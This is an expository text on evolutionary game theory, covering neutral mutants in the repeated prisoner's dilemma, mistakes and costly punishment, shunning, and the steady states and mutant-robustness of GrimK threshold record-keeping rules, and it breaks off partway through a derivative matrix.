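In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no strategy can keep out every mutant if another round is likely enough. García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that every equilibrium then has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. More memory or cleverer reasoning doesn't help, because the result covers every deterministic strategy.

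In a finite population, an indirect invasion has to start with drift. García and van Veelen simulated such populations, starting with everyone defecting and letting mutation build strategies of any length. With the payoffs used above and a mutation probability of one in ten thousand, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves between equilibria in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. In larger populations, a mutant who earns less than the incumbents is less likely to take over by luck, so most moves out of an equilibrium start with a neutral mutant.

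The amount of cooperation over the long run depends on how mutants arise. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared the eight rules that each consist of a first move, a fixed reply to cooperation and a fixed reply to defection. If a mutation could turn any rule into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common rule under a wide range of conditions. If a mutation could change only one of the three instructions, Always Defect overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower intensity of selection. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so comparing payoffs alone couldn't have predicted the difference.

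### What mistakes change

All these mutants are neutral because their different punishments are never used. If players who mean to cooperate sometimes defect by accident, every punishment is used occasionally, so players who punish differently earn different amounts. The mutants are then no longer neutral, but the incumbents don't necessarily benefit.

Tit-for-tat can't keep out unconditional cooperators when players sometimes defect by accident. Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat and Bob defects by accident. If Alice retaliates, Bob retaliates in turn, and they take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Assuming a next round and no further accidents, she gets 2.57 from the rest of the partnership. If she lets the defection pass, both go back to cooperating and she gets 4. Unconditional cooperators would let it pass, so they have an advantage over the tit-for-tat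 players around them, whereas without accidents they would only do equally well.

A punishment rule must make punishing in the punisher's own interest when the time comes. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that when players make mistakes, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of behaviour. He found that Always Defect and a modified tit-for-tat both meet this condition.

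In the modified version, a player who has defected by accident accepts one round of punishment without hitting back. Take Bob's accident again:

- If Alice punishes him, she earns 1.5 in the next round while he cooperates, and then both cooperate. Her total is 4.5, compared with 4 if she forgives him.
- If Bob accepts the punishment, he loses 0.5 and then cooperation resumes, for a total of 2.5. If he defects once more and accepts it a round later, he gets 1.875.

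Both strictly prefer to follow the rule. An unconditional cooperator now loses 0.5 every time he leaves an accident unpunished, so selection can remove him. This may be slow, because with a 1% chance of an accident per round, he loses only about 0.015 over a partnership worth about 4. Selection for the rule weakens as accidents become rarer, and in a small population chance could easily outweigh it.

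Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, got more out of mistakes than stability. They showed that mistakes can get rid of uncooperative rules. In Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, the example is a rule under which both players cooperate in one round and defect in the next, and so on, with permanent defection if anyone breaks the pattern. Without mistakes no mutant can do better. If he breaks the pattern, he is punished for ever, and if he keeps to it, he earns the same half of the cooperative payoff as everyone else. (Maskin calls this evolutionarily stable, but it is only neutrally stable.)

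Suppose accidents occasionally break the pattern, and a mutant follows the rule until that happens, then cooperates once as a signal. If his partner does the same, they cooperate from then on; otherwise he defects forever, like an incumbent. Very patient players care about their average payoff over a very long partnership, and one failed signal barely changes that average. So after an accident, the mutant does about as well against incumbents as an incumbent does. Against another mutant, he gets nearly 1 per round in the long run, while an incumbent facing a mutant gets 0.

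Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the same trick works against any rule that wastes a substantial part of the gains from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If mistakes are rare enough and players patient enough, a stable rule must be almost fully cooperative. They also proved that such rules exist. One is to cooperate in the first round and after any round in which both players made the same choice, and to defect otherwise. After a mistake, both players defect once and then cooperate again. If Bob defects by mistake and Alice follows the rule, she gets 0 in the next round and 3 in total. An unconditional cooperator in her place would get −2 in total, because Bob would exploit her in every later round.

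This is consistent with Boyd's finding that Always Defect is stable, because his result holds for players who care about the payoff they lose when a signal fails. The barrier that protects defectors shrinks as partnerships get longer. Against tit-for-tat in the example, it is one sixth when partnerships last four rounds on average and about 0.5% when they last a hundred. Always Defect is an ESS in both cases, but with hundred-round partnerships it can keep out only a very small group of mutants.

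### Punishment that costs the punisher

So far, players have punished by defecting. In larger groups people also punish by confronting a cheat, fining him or fighting him, and the punisher gives up something beyond what he has already contributed to the group. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain in *Why people punish defectors* that punishers provide a public good, because everyone benefits when cheating is unprofitable. So a player can do better by contributing to the group's work and leaving the punishing to others. Such players are called second-order free riders.

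*The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003) uses payoffs that show how large the temptation is. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.2. Punishing lowers it by 0.2 times the share of the group that defects, and a defector loses 0.8 times the share that punishes.

- With no defectors and no mistakes, punishers and mere contributors earn the same, so mere contributors are neutral mutants.
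- If 2% of intended contributions fail by mistake, a punisher pays 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 that a mere contributor saves.
- Defection pays once the expected punishment is less than the cost of contributing. With these numbers, that happens when punishers fall below a quarter of the group.

Mistakes therefore put punishers at a disadvantage here, although they helped Boyd's modified tit-for-tat, in which Alice gained 0.5 by punishing an accident. Because punishing an accident now lowers her payoff, selection slowly replaces punishers with people who contribute but don't punish, and defectors then invade.

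García and Traulsen found the same succession in simulations without mistakes, where contributors replaced punishers by drift and defectors then replaced contributors. Their players could also stay out of the game as loners for a fixed payoff, which let the population return from defection to cooperation. When all mutations were equally likely, selection led to populations of mostly punishers. When mutations that brought loners back into the game were much rarer, the population could spend most of its time with nobody playing.

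To look for an answer, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson simulated competition between 128 groups over 2,000 periods. One group began with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors. People tended to imitate whoever earned more. Occasionally two groups came into conflict, and the one with fewer defectors was more likely to win and replace the other. Without punishment, competition between groups sustained cooperation only in small groups, but punishment allowed it to do so in much larger ones.

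The reason is that, in a cooperative group, punishing is a much smaller handicap than contributing. Someone who contributes is 0.2 behind someone who doesn't, however many others contribute. Someone who punishes falls behind someone who only contributes in proportion to how much defection there is, and in a cooperative group the gap is 0.004, a fiftieth as much. A modest amount of competition between groups can make up for a gap that small. In simulations where punishers lost a fixed amount regardless of the number of defectors, punishment no longer helped. The finding therefore depends on punishers losing little when defection is rare, and it wouldn't apply to a police force that draws the same salary in quiet years. It also requires groups that compete and remain different from each other, so it wouldn't apply to a single large population of strangers.

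Later work added more mechanisms. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, objected that models had punishers act without coordination, whereas real people often punish free riders together when it is worthwhile. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) combines competition between groups with the freedom not to participate.

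### Punishing by withholding help

Another reply is to choose a punishment that the punisher loses nothing by carrying out. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, modelled groups whose members first decide whether to contribute to a joint project and then help each other over many periods. In each period one member is in need, and every other member can give him a benefit b by giving up c. "Shunners" contribute and help, but they refuse to help anyone in bad standing. A player who didn't contribute to the project is in bad standing for life. A player who fails to help someone in good standing falls into bad standing until he next helps, but he can refuse someone in bad standing without losing his good standing.

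Let C be the cost of contributing to the project, n the size of the group, w the chance of another period and e the chance that someone who means to help fails to. Rare defectors can't invade a population of Shunners if

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > C.

The left side is the gain a member can expect from mutual help over his life. In one example (n = 100, w = 0.95, e = 0.05, b = 2, c = 1 and C = 5), this gain is about 17.9, so a defector saves 5 but loses much more.

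The second-order free rider in this model is a player who contributes and then helps everyone, regardless of standing. He can't invade if wec > 0, which holds whenever helping lowers the helper's payoff, mistakes happen and the helping goes on for more than one period. Shunners do better because they refuse to help group members who accidentally failed to help in the previous period, and so keep c, which the indiscriminate helper loses. Mistakes therefore favour the punisher again, as they did in Boyd's modified tit-for-tat.

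*Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, a comment in *Nature*, objected that the model leaves out players who contribute to the project and then accept help without giving any. Under the model's rules, such a player would lose his good standing and others would refuse to help him, so the objection seems weaker when helping goes on for many periods. A more serious limitation is that the model assumes everyone in the group knows everyone else's history and agrees on what happened. Panchanathan and Boyd left out errors of perception because they made the mathematics intractable.

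The inequality also leaves out the project's benefit, so shunning can enforce any norm that costs less than exclusion does, including one that harms the group. Shunning is also hard to establish. Suppose the population consists of "Reciprocators", who help each other but ignore whether anyone contributes to the project. A few Shunners arrive and refuse to help them because they didn't contribute. The Reciprocators consider one another in good standing, so they see this refusal as unjustified and refuse to help the Shunners in return. With b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.95, and leaving out mistakes, a rare Shunner loses mutual help worth about 18, in addition to the cost of contributing. If groups form at random, each rule is stable against a few players who use the other. So mutants who differ from the majority about whom to punish can fail for that reason alone, even if their rule would make everyone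 better off.

GrimK uses the same kind of punishment. A player who refuses a partner with a bad record avoids losing l in the current round but, unlike a Shunner, gets a mark for refusing.

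## How a threshold punishment rule supports cooperation in a steady state

Under GrimK, a player who refuses to cooperate with a partner who has a bad record earns a mark, so good records go bad faster when more of the population has bad records. This feedback could leave almost nobody with a good record, depending on how long players live, how often noise adds a false mark and how many marks the rule tolerates. Clark and colleagues reduce the problem to one equation for the share of players with good records and two inequalities for the players' incentives.

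### How fast good records go bad

A player with a good record meets a partner with a good record with probability μ. Both then cooperate, and she avoids a mark unless noise adds one. She therefore goes unmarked in a period with probability (1 − ε)μ and gets a mark with probability 1 − (1 − ε)μ. These probabilities are the same for every good record, from zero marks to K − 1.

Write μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on for the shares of the population with 0, 1, 2 and more marks. In a steady state, as many players enter each record per period as leave it. The only players who enter record 0 are newborns, a share 1 − γ of the population. A player stays at record 0 only if she survives and avoids a mark, which happens with probability γ(1 − ε)μ. Everyone else leaves, so

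1 − γ = (1 − γ(1 − ε)μ) × μ₀.

The players who enter a later good record k are those who had k − 1 marks, got another one and survived. They leave it in the same way as before, so

γ(1 − (1 − ε)μ) × μₖ₋₁ = (1 − γ(1 − ε)μ) × μₖ.

Each share is therefore a fixed fraction β of the one before it:

β = γ(1 − (1 − ε)μ) / (1 − γ(1 − ε)μ).

This fraction, β, is also the probability that a player with a good record reaches the next record by getting a new mark before she dies. In every period she either dies, survives with a new mark, or survives without one and faces the same odds again.

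The equation for record 0 gives μ₀ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)μ), which equals 1 − β. The share with k marks is then βᵏ(1 − β) for every k below K. Adding up these shares from 0 to K − 1 gives the **steady-state condition**

μ = 1 − βᴷ.

The share of players with bad records equals βᴷ, the chance that a newborn lives long enough to collect K marks. Players die at the same rate at every age, so someone whose record has just gone bad can expect to live as long from then on as a newborn can. If a tenth of newborns eventually get bad records, then a tenth of the population has a bad record at any moment.

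The condition does not give μ directly, because β also depends on μ. When more players have good records, good players get fewer marks, which keeps more records good. A solution always exists. At μ = 0 the right-hand side is 1 − γᴷ, which is above 0, and at μ = 1 it is below 1, so the two sides must be equal somewhere in between. There can be more than one solution, but never more than K + 1, since the condition is a polynomial equation of degree K + 1 in μ. Grim2 had three steady states in the earlier example because its condition has three solutions.

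### What each record is worth

Let Vₖ be the average payoff per period that a player with k marks can expect over the rest of her life. A player with a good record earns 1 when she meets a good partner and 0 when she meets a bad one, so she earns μ per period on average. A player with a bad record earns 0 for the rest of her life. For a good record,

Vₖ = (1 − γ)μ + γ(1 − ε)μVₖ + γ(1 − (1 − ε)μ)Vₖ₊₁.

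The first term is today's payoff, the second covers the case where she survives unmarked, and the third covers the case where she survives with a new mark. Solving for Vₖ gives Vₖ = (1 − β)μ + βVₖ₊₁. Since a record of K is worth nothing, working backwards from there gives

Vₖ = (1 − βᴷ⁻ᵏ)μ.

A player with k marks needs K − k more before her record is bad, and she lives long enough to get them with probability βᴷ⁻ᵏ. For a newborn, V₀ = (1 − βᴷ)μ = μ². This is also the average payoff in the population, because a share μ² of meetings are between two good players, who earn 1 each, and players in all other meetings earn 0.

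### Two temptations

Cooperating saves a player from another mark with probability 1 − ε. If she has k marks, this adds the following to her later payoffs:

vₖ = (1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) × (Vₖ − Vₖ₊₁).

The factor γ appears because she benefits only if she survives. Dividing by 1 − γ turns an average per period into a total over her expected life, which she can compare with today's payoff. The result is the v from the earlier argument about Alice, and it must lie between g and l for every good record.

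From the formula for Vₖ, the difference Vₖ − Vₖ₊₁ is βᴷ⁻ᵏ⁻¹(1 − β)μ. Each additional mark multiplies this difference by 1/β, so a mark lowers a player's value more the closer the player is to the threshold. It is therefore enough to check that v is above g for a newborn and below l for a player with K − 1 marks, since v then lies between g and l for every player with a good record. Players with bad records lose nothing from another mark and meet only defectors, so they strictly prefer to defect.

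**A newborn must not cheat a good partner.** She has K marks to go before anyone refuses her, which makes her the good player most tempted to defect. Substituting β and the steady-state condition into v₀ > g gives

(1 − ε)(1 − μ)μ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ) > g.

**A player one step from a bad record must not cooperate with a bad partner.** This is a temptation to be too kind. Suppose Alice has K − 1 marks and meets Bob, whose record is bad. Bob is going to defect. The rule tells Alice to defect as well, which ruins her record for life. She could instead cooperate, lose l today and probably keep her good record. What she would save is worth

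v at K − 1 marks = γ(1 − ε)μ / (1 − γ(1 − ε)μ).

For her to refuse Bob willingly, this has to be less than l, or equivalently

μ < l / ((1 + l)γ(1 − ε)).

The second condition limits how many players can have good records. If nearly everyone has one, keeping a good record is so valuable that players near the threshold would rather let a bad partner exploit them than lose their record by punishing, so they would not follow the punishment rule.

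### An example with five marks

Clark and colleagues simulate an invasion using Grim5 with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, g = 0.4 and l = 2.8. The steady-state condition has a single solution, μ ≈ 0.900.

In that steady state, a good player gets a mark in about 19% of periods. About ten percentage points of this come from meeting bad partners and nine from noise. So β is 0.9 × 0.190/(1 − 0.81 × 0.900), or about 0.631, and the population looks like this:

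| Marks | Share of population | Average payoff per period over the rest of life | What cooperating adds to later payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.369 | 0.810 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.757 | 0.676 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.673 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.541 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.332 | 2.69 |
| 5 or more | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

About 81% of meetings are cooperative. A newborn lives ten periods on average and can expect to earn 8.1 over her life, compared with 10 if everyone always cooperated.

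For every good record, the last column lies between g = 0.4 and l = 2.8, so Grim5 is a strict equilibrium, but only narrowly. A newborn who cheats a good partner gains 0.4 today and gives up 0.427 later. A player with four marks could lose 2.8 by cooperating with a bad partner to protect something worth 2.69. The margins are much wider for players with one, two or three marks. In terms of the good-record share, 0.900 has to be below 2.8/(3.8 × 0.81) = 0.910. If g rose to 0.43 or l fell to 2.6, Grim5 would no longer be an equilibrium in this population.

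Each mark multiplies the value in the last column by 1/β, about 1.58, so the value grows by a factor of 6.3 from a clean record to four marks. Since g and l differ by a factor of 7, the five good records barely fit between them.

### Why the threshold can be neither too low nor too high

Solving the steady-state condition for neighbouring thresholds, with everything else unchanged, shows how much depends on K:

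| Rule | Good-record share μ | What cooperating adds for a newborn (has to exceed 0.4) | What it adds one step from a bad record (has to be below 2.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grim3 | 0.370 | 0.315 | 0.43 |
| Grim4 | 0.547 | 0.439 | 0.79 |
| Grim5 | 0.900 | 0.427 | 2.69 |
| Grim6 | 0.982 | 0.135 | 3.89 |

Grim3 is too strict to support cooperation. Noise and refusals push nearly two thirds of the population over the threshold, so a good record has little value, because a player who has one meets another good player only 37% of the time. A newborn who cheats gains 0.4 and loses only 0.315 in later payoffs.

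Grim6 is too lenient, and it fails both conditions. Fewer than 2% of newborns ever collect six marks, so a newborn who cheats a good partner gives up only 0.135 in future payoff. A player with five marks, by contrast, has too much to lose. Almost everyone around her is good, and avoiding a sixth mark is worth 3.89 to her, so she would accept a loss of 2.8 against a bad partner to avoid it.

Grim4 and Grim5 both satisfy the incentive conditions, but Grim5 supports much more cooperation. The difference of one mark raises the share of players with good records from 55% to 90% and the share of cooperative meetings from 30% to 81%. Under Grim4, a good player gets a mark in about half of all periods, mostly for refusing bad partners. Under Grim5, there are fewer bad partners to refuse, so good players get fewer marks, which in turn keeps the number of bad partners low. Both rules are strict equilibria,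 and the incentive conditions do not favour the better one.

The threshold has to rise with players' average lifespan. If players kept Grim5 but lived 100 periods on average instead of ten, they would have far more time to collect five marks, and only about 5% of the population would have a good record. Clark and colleagues point out that with any fixed K, almost everyone in a population of sufficiently long-lived players would have a bad record.

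The newborn's condition itself, however, contains μ, ε and g but not γ. Once the good-record share is given, it makes no difference to the newborn's incentive whether short lives and a low threshold produced it or long lives and a high one. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, solve the condition for μ and find that the share has to lie between

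(1 + g − √((1 + g)² − 4g/(1 − ε)))/2 and (1 + g + √((1 + g)² − 4g/(1 − ε)))/2.

With g = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, these limits are 0.487 and 0.913. The condition for players near the threshold lowers the upper limit to 0.910. So in the example, any threshold rule with a good-record share between 0.487 and 0.910 is a strict equilibrium, and the steady states of Grim4 and Grim5 fall in this range. If g = 0.4 and the noise ε is above about 0.18, the number under the root in the formula is negative, so no threshold rule can sustain cooperation, however long people live.

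A rule can also be an equilibrium in several steady states. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, Grim2 has steady states with good-record shares of about 0.67, 0.85 and 0.998. Clark and colleagues note that Grim2 is an equilibrium in all three if g is below 0.171 and l is above 3.77.

### The limit with long lives and little noise

The example depends on particular values of γ and ε. To see what the payoffs alone allow, theorists let lives become very long and noise very rare, so that γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0. Theorem 1 of Clark and colleagues covers this limit. The largest good-record share that any GrimK equilibrium can have approaches

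- l/(1 + l) if g is below that number,
- 0 if g is above it.

The upper limit on μ, the share of good players, comes from the incentives of a player with K − 1 marks. When lives are long and there is almost no noise, she is likely to get her last mark only by meeting a bad partner. If she cooperates with him, she loses l but can expect μ/(1 − μ) cooperative meetings before the next bad partner, which is nine if 90% of the population is good. She refuses to cooperate only if μ/(1 − μ) < l, or equivalently μ < l/(1 + l).

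In addition, μ must be greater than g. A newborn would earn 1 per period in a life of uninterrupted cooperation but earns μ² on average, so her average loss is 1 − μ², or (1 − μ)(1 + μ). While her record is clean, she meets a bad partner with probability 1 − μ. She then loses a payoff of 1 and gets a mark. The mark has to lower her later payoffs by more than g, since otherwise she would cheat good partners. Her average loss is therefore more than (1 − μ)(1 + g), so μ must exceed g.

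Cooperation is possible in the limit only if the floor g is below the ceiling l/(1 + l). This is stricter than g < l, and it rules out every game in which g is 1 or more, because l/(1 + l) is always below 1. Clark and colleagues explain the failure at high g as "snowballing". To deter cheating, a mark has to reduce its owner's later payoffs by at least g, and GrimK can impose that loss only by replacing later mutual cooperation with mutual defection. But the partners in those meetings defect too, so each of them gets a mark, which must also reduce its owner's payoffs by at least g. The chain of defections can die out if g is below 1, but if g is 1 or more, every mark leads on average to at least one more, and no threshold rule except Grim0 is an equilibrium for any γ and ε.

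When g is less than l/(1 + l) and lives are long enough, a suitable K brings the share of players with good records as close as we like to any value between the two. K must be a whole number, so a given population can reach only some shares, but the gaps between them shrink to zero as lives get longer.

The two shops from the earlier example of price competition have g = 0.5 and l = 1.5. In a large population of such shops, threshold rules could keep up to 60% of records good, which makes 36% of meetings cooperative. With g fixed at 0.5, the maximum share of good records jumps from 0 to about one half as l rises past 1, because the ceiling then exceeds the floor. The maximum approaches 1 as l grows further.

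For l = 2.8 the ceiling is 0.737, well below the 0.900 that Grim5 achieved with shorter lives and more noise. Longer lives and more accurate records can reduce cooperation because both make a good record more valuable to a player who is about to lose it, and so make her readier to cooperate with bad partners. In the Grim5 example, γ(1 − ε) is 0.81, which raises the ceiling from 0.737 to 0.910. Clark and colleagues find the same pattern with g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, where the limit is 0.714. The maximum is higher than this limit at a range of moderate values of γ and ε, and lower only if lives are very short or noise is very common.

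The theorem identifies which steady states are equilibria, but doesn't show that a population would reach the best of them. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and the same g and l as before, Grim37 has steady states with good-record shares of about 0.58, about 0.71 and almost 1. It is a strict equilibrium in the first two but not in the third, where newborns could cheat with almost no consequences because hardly anyone ever gets near 37 marks.

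### Whether another rule could do better

GrimK is only one of many ways a population could draw the line between good and bad records. It could, for example, call a record bad once defections make up more than a certain fraction of a player's actions. Clark and colleagues therefore consider all **trigger strategies**, which can divide records into good and bad in any way, but require cooperation only between two players with good records and never let a bad record become good again.

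In the limit of long lives and little noise, no trigger strategy supports a larger share of good records than GrimK does. The proof uses the same two temptations. Under any trigger strategy, the most valuable record is a good one, and a player who has it must not want to cheat, so μ must exceed g. Some good record is also one defection away from turning bad, and a player who has it must not want to cooperate with bad partners, so μ can't exceed l/(1 + l). Clark and colleagues report that letting cooperation improve a player's record, instead of only slowing its decline, doesn't support a larger share either.

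Strategies outside this class can do better, for example by not requiring players near the threshold to refuse bad partners. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.05, g = 0.5 and l = 1, a threshold rule would need a good-record share above 0.560 to satisfy newborns and below 0.554 to satisfy players one step from a bad record, so only Grim0 works. Clark and colleagues find a cooperative equilibrium for these values in which players with up to three marks behave as under GrimK, those with exactly four cooperate with everyone, and those with five or more always defect. About 75% of the population then has fewer than five marks. Players with four marks lose 1 whenever they meet a defector, but they usually avoid a fifth mark, which slows the flow into bad records enough to sustain cooperation.

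In their 2021 article on record-keeping, Clark and colleagues show that records listing a player's actions in order can support more cooperation than threshold rules do. If g < l, and either g < 1 or l > g + g², there are strict equilibria in which nearly everyone cooperates in the limit. For g = 0.4 and l = 2.8, threshold rules reach a good-record share of at most 0.737, while the strategies in these equilibria come close to full cooperation.

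Some alternatives to GrimK split time into separate threads. A defection in period 1 might affect how others treat a player in periods 11, 21 and 31 but not in between. A good record in any one thread is then worth less, so players are no longer too eager to protect it. But players must know when each action took place and track the right thread. GrimK requires only a count, which makes it easier to believe that a population of strangers would use it.

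### Groups that contribute to a public good

Clark and colleagues also extend the rule to groups of n players who meet at random and decide separately whether to contribute to something that benefits them all. Each member receives f(x) when x members contribute, and a contributor pays c. Here g is what a player saves, on balance, by not contributing when all the others do, and l is what she saves when none of them do. Complementarity means that each further contribution adds more than the one before. (If each adds less, the only strict equilibrium is that nobody ever contributes.) Under the group version of GrimK, all members contribute if every record in the group is below K, and otherwise none do. In the limit of long lives and little noise, the largest good-record share is

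(l/(f(n) − c + l))^(1/(n−1)),

provided that g is less than l times the difference between 1 and this number. If g is greater, the share is 0. With n = 2 and f(2) − c = 1, this is the earlier theorem. For a case with three players, suppose that contributing costs 10 and that the first, second and third contributions are worth 4, 5 and 9 to every member. Then f(3) − c = 8, l = 10 − 4 = 6 and g = 10 − 9 = 1. The largest share is the square root of 6/14, or about 0.65, and g is comfortably below its limit of about 2.1. Even so, only about 28% of groups would contribute, because a single bad record is enough to stop the other two members.

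## First condition: a nearby steady state survives the arrival of mutants

The steady states in the previous section are for a population in which everyone follows GrimK. If a share δ of the population uses a different threshold, the incumbents meet a different mix of partners and collect marks at a different rate. The share of incumbents with good records then has to settle at a new value, which may not be close to the old one.

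### What the definition requires

Clark and colleagues call a GrimK equilibrium with good-record share μ **steady-state robust to mutants** if the following holds for every other threshold K′ and every α > 0. There is a tolerance δ* > 0 such that, whenever a share δ < δ* of players follow GrimK′ and all the others follow GrimK,

- some steady state has an incumbent good-record share within α of μ, and
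- following GrimK is strictly optimal there.

Suppose Alice doubts that an equilibrium is robust and Bob defends it. Alice first names the mutants' threshold K′ and the closeness α that she demands. Bob then names a tolerance δ*, which can depend on her choices. He wins if both conditions hold for every share of mutants below δ*. The equilibrium is robust if Bob can win whatever Alice names.

Because Bob chooses last, his tolerance can depend on both of Alice's choices. If she demands a closer steady state, he may have to allow fewer mutants. His tolerances may also shrink towards zero as she goes through the infinite list of thresholds, and the equilibrium still counts as robust, so the definition does not require a uniform barrier. Alice can name only one threshold at a time, so the definition does not cover a population with 1% Grim1 mutants and 1% Grim9 mutants. The mutants' share stays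 fixed at δ, whatever they earn.

Bob only has to produce one suitable steady state. Other steady states may exist, including some with far less cooperation, and the population might end up in one of those.

In the article itself, Clark and colleagues summarise robustness as the existence of a steady state in which GrimK remains strictly optimal. The formal definition also requires the good-record share in that steady state to be close to its old value. If it is, the incumbents' whole distribution of records is also close to the old one. This is because the good-record share equals 1 − βᴷ, where β is the chance that a player with a good record lives to get another mark. The good-record share therefore determines β, and β determines the fraction of incumbents with each number of marks.

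The robustness theorem applies when g < l/(1 + l), the condition under which threshold rules can support cooperation in the limit of long lives and little noise. Under this condition, there is a family of GrimK equilibria whose good-record shares approach the maximum, l/(1 + l), in that limit, and these equilibria are steady-state robust once γ is close enough to 1 and ε close enough to 0. Requiring robustness therefore doesn't reduce the cooperation that threshold rules can achieve in the limit. But the theorem doesn't cover every GrimK equilibrium or quantify how many mutants a population can tolerate.

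### How a steady state can disappear

Suppose that incumbents with good records cooperate in a share x of their matches. The rate at which they collect marks depends only on x, so the argument from the previous section gives their good-record share as

G(x) = 1 − β(x)ᴷ.

G rises with x, because players get fewer marks when they cooperate more often. If everyone follows GrimK, players with good records cooperate whenever they meet each other, so x equals the share of players with good records. A steady state is then a solution of x = G(x). On a graph, steady states are the points where the curve G crosses the diagonal.

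Now let a share δ of players always defect. They get a mark in every period, so a mutant has K marks after K periods if he lives that long, which happens with probability γᴷ. The other 1 − γᴷ of the mutants are still young enough to have good records, and incumbents cooperate with them. The condition for a steady state becomes

x = (1 − δ)G(x) + δ(1 − γᴷ).

This equation, like the condition for a single rule, always has a solution. So some steady state exists after the mutants arrive, but it may be far from the old one.

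Grim2 with γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02 is a good example, because it has three steady states before any mutants arrive. With g = 0.3 and l = 4, it is a strict equilibrium in the most cooperative of them, where 98.6% of records are good. Clark and colleagues don't work out what defectors would do to these steady states, but the equation is easy to solve numerically:

| Share of players who always defect | Incumbents' good-record share in each steady state |
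| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.647, 0.918, 0.986 |
| 0.4% | 0.643, 0.940, 0.975 |
| 0.6% | 0.642 |
| 1% | 0.638 |

As the defectors' share grows, the upper two steady states move towards each other. They meet at a good-record share of about 0.96 when roughly 0.56% of players are defectors. With more defectors than that, neither exists, and only the least cooperative steady state remains.

This is why the definition needs its first condition. Before the mutants arrived, every player at 0.986 strictly preferred to follow Grim2. But those preferences depended on a mix of records that can no longer reproduce itself, so we can't infer from them whether anyone will follow the rule afterwards.

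Even so, this steady state meets the first condition against defectors, because Bob can name a tolerance below 0.56%. The definition requires only a positive tolerance, so a very fragile population could still meet the condition.

Ecologists have studied a similar problem in resident populations with several attractors, meaning states or cycles to which a population returns after a small disturbance. In *Invasion dynamics and attractor inheritance*, Geritz, Gyllenberg and colleagues (2002) proved that the combined size of the resident and mutant groups stays within any chosen distance of the residents' old attractor if the rare mutant's strategy is similar enough to the residents'. The population can switch to another attractor only near points where the old one changes abruptly, for example by merging with an unstable state and vanishing. In *The resident strikes back*, Mylius and Diekmann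 worked through an example of such a switch, in which annual and biennial organisms compete. In the extreme case, called evolutionary suicide, a successful invasion drives both mutants and residents extinct.

That theorem doesn't settle the question for threshold rules. Geritz and colleagues consider mutants that may become common but must be similar to the residents, whereas steady-state robustness is defined for mutants that must stay rare but can be as different from the incumbents as Always Defect is from Grim5. Since K is a whole number, even the most similar mutants differ from the incumbents by a full mark.

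### Four equations for two groups

Always Defect is the easiest mutant to analyse, because it behaves the same way towards everyone. A mutant with a threshold above zero compares his partner's record with K′ instead of K. To follow both groups, we need to know how many players of each kind have records below K and how many have records below K′.

Let I(K) and I(K′) be the shares of incumbents with fewer than K and fewer than K′ marks, and let M(K) and M(K′) be the corresponding shares of mutants. Clark and colleagues write out the case where the mutants are stricter, so K′ is smaller than K.

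An incumbent with a good record cooperates with anyone who has fewer than K marks. The chance of meeting such a partner is

x = (1 − δ)I(K) + δM(K).

A mutant with fewer than K′ marks cooperates only with partners who also have fewer than K′. The chance of meeting one is

z = (1 − δ)I(K′) + δM(K′).

In a steady state, the four shares satisfy

- I(K) = 1 − β(x)ᴷ
- I(K′) = 1 − β(x)ᴷ′
- M(K′) = 1 − β(z)ᴷ′
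- M(K) = 1 − γᴷ⁻ᴷ′β(z)ᴷ′

The first three have the same form as the steady-state condition for a single rule. The fourth differs because a mutant who has reached K′ marks regards his own record as bad and defects from then on. He gets a mark every period, so he reaches K marks if he survives another K − K′ periods.

Suppose a few Grim1 mutants enter the Grim5 population from the previous section, where γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. About 90% of incumbents have fewer than five marks, but only 37% have none, and a clean mutant cooperates only with that 37%. The mutants therefore defect often and lose their clean records quickly. Only 14% of them have no marks, while 44% have fewer than five, which is a good record by the incumbents' standard. Incumbents cooperate with all of that 44%, and most of these mutants defect on them.

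If the mutants are more lenient than the incumbents, the roles are reversed. The incumbents now defect in every period once they have K marks, so I(K′) contains the extra power of γ and M(K) does not. Clark and colleagues omit this case as analogous.

### From four equations to one slope

With no mutants present, the four equations have a known solution in which I(K) is the old good-record share μ and the other three shares follow from it. M(K) and M(K′) then describe what would happen to a single mutant, who is too rare to affect anyone else. The proof has to show that a nearby solution still exists when δ is slightly above zero.

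The implicit function theorem is the tool for this. With a single equation, a curve that crosses the diagonal at an angle will still cross it after a slight shift, at a point close to the old one. If the curve only touches the diagonal without crossing it, a slight shift can separate the two. With several equations, "crossing at an angle" means that the matrix of derivatives has a nonzero determinant.

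To form the matrix, move everything in each equation to the left-hand side and ask how that side changes when one of the four shares changes. At δ = 0 the result is as follows, where G′ is the slope of G and an asterisk marks an entry that doesn't affect the determinant:

| Equation for | Change in I(K) | Change in I(K′) | Change in M(K) | Change in M(K′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I(K) | 1 − G′(μ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
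| I(K′) | * | 1 | 0 | 0 |
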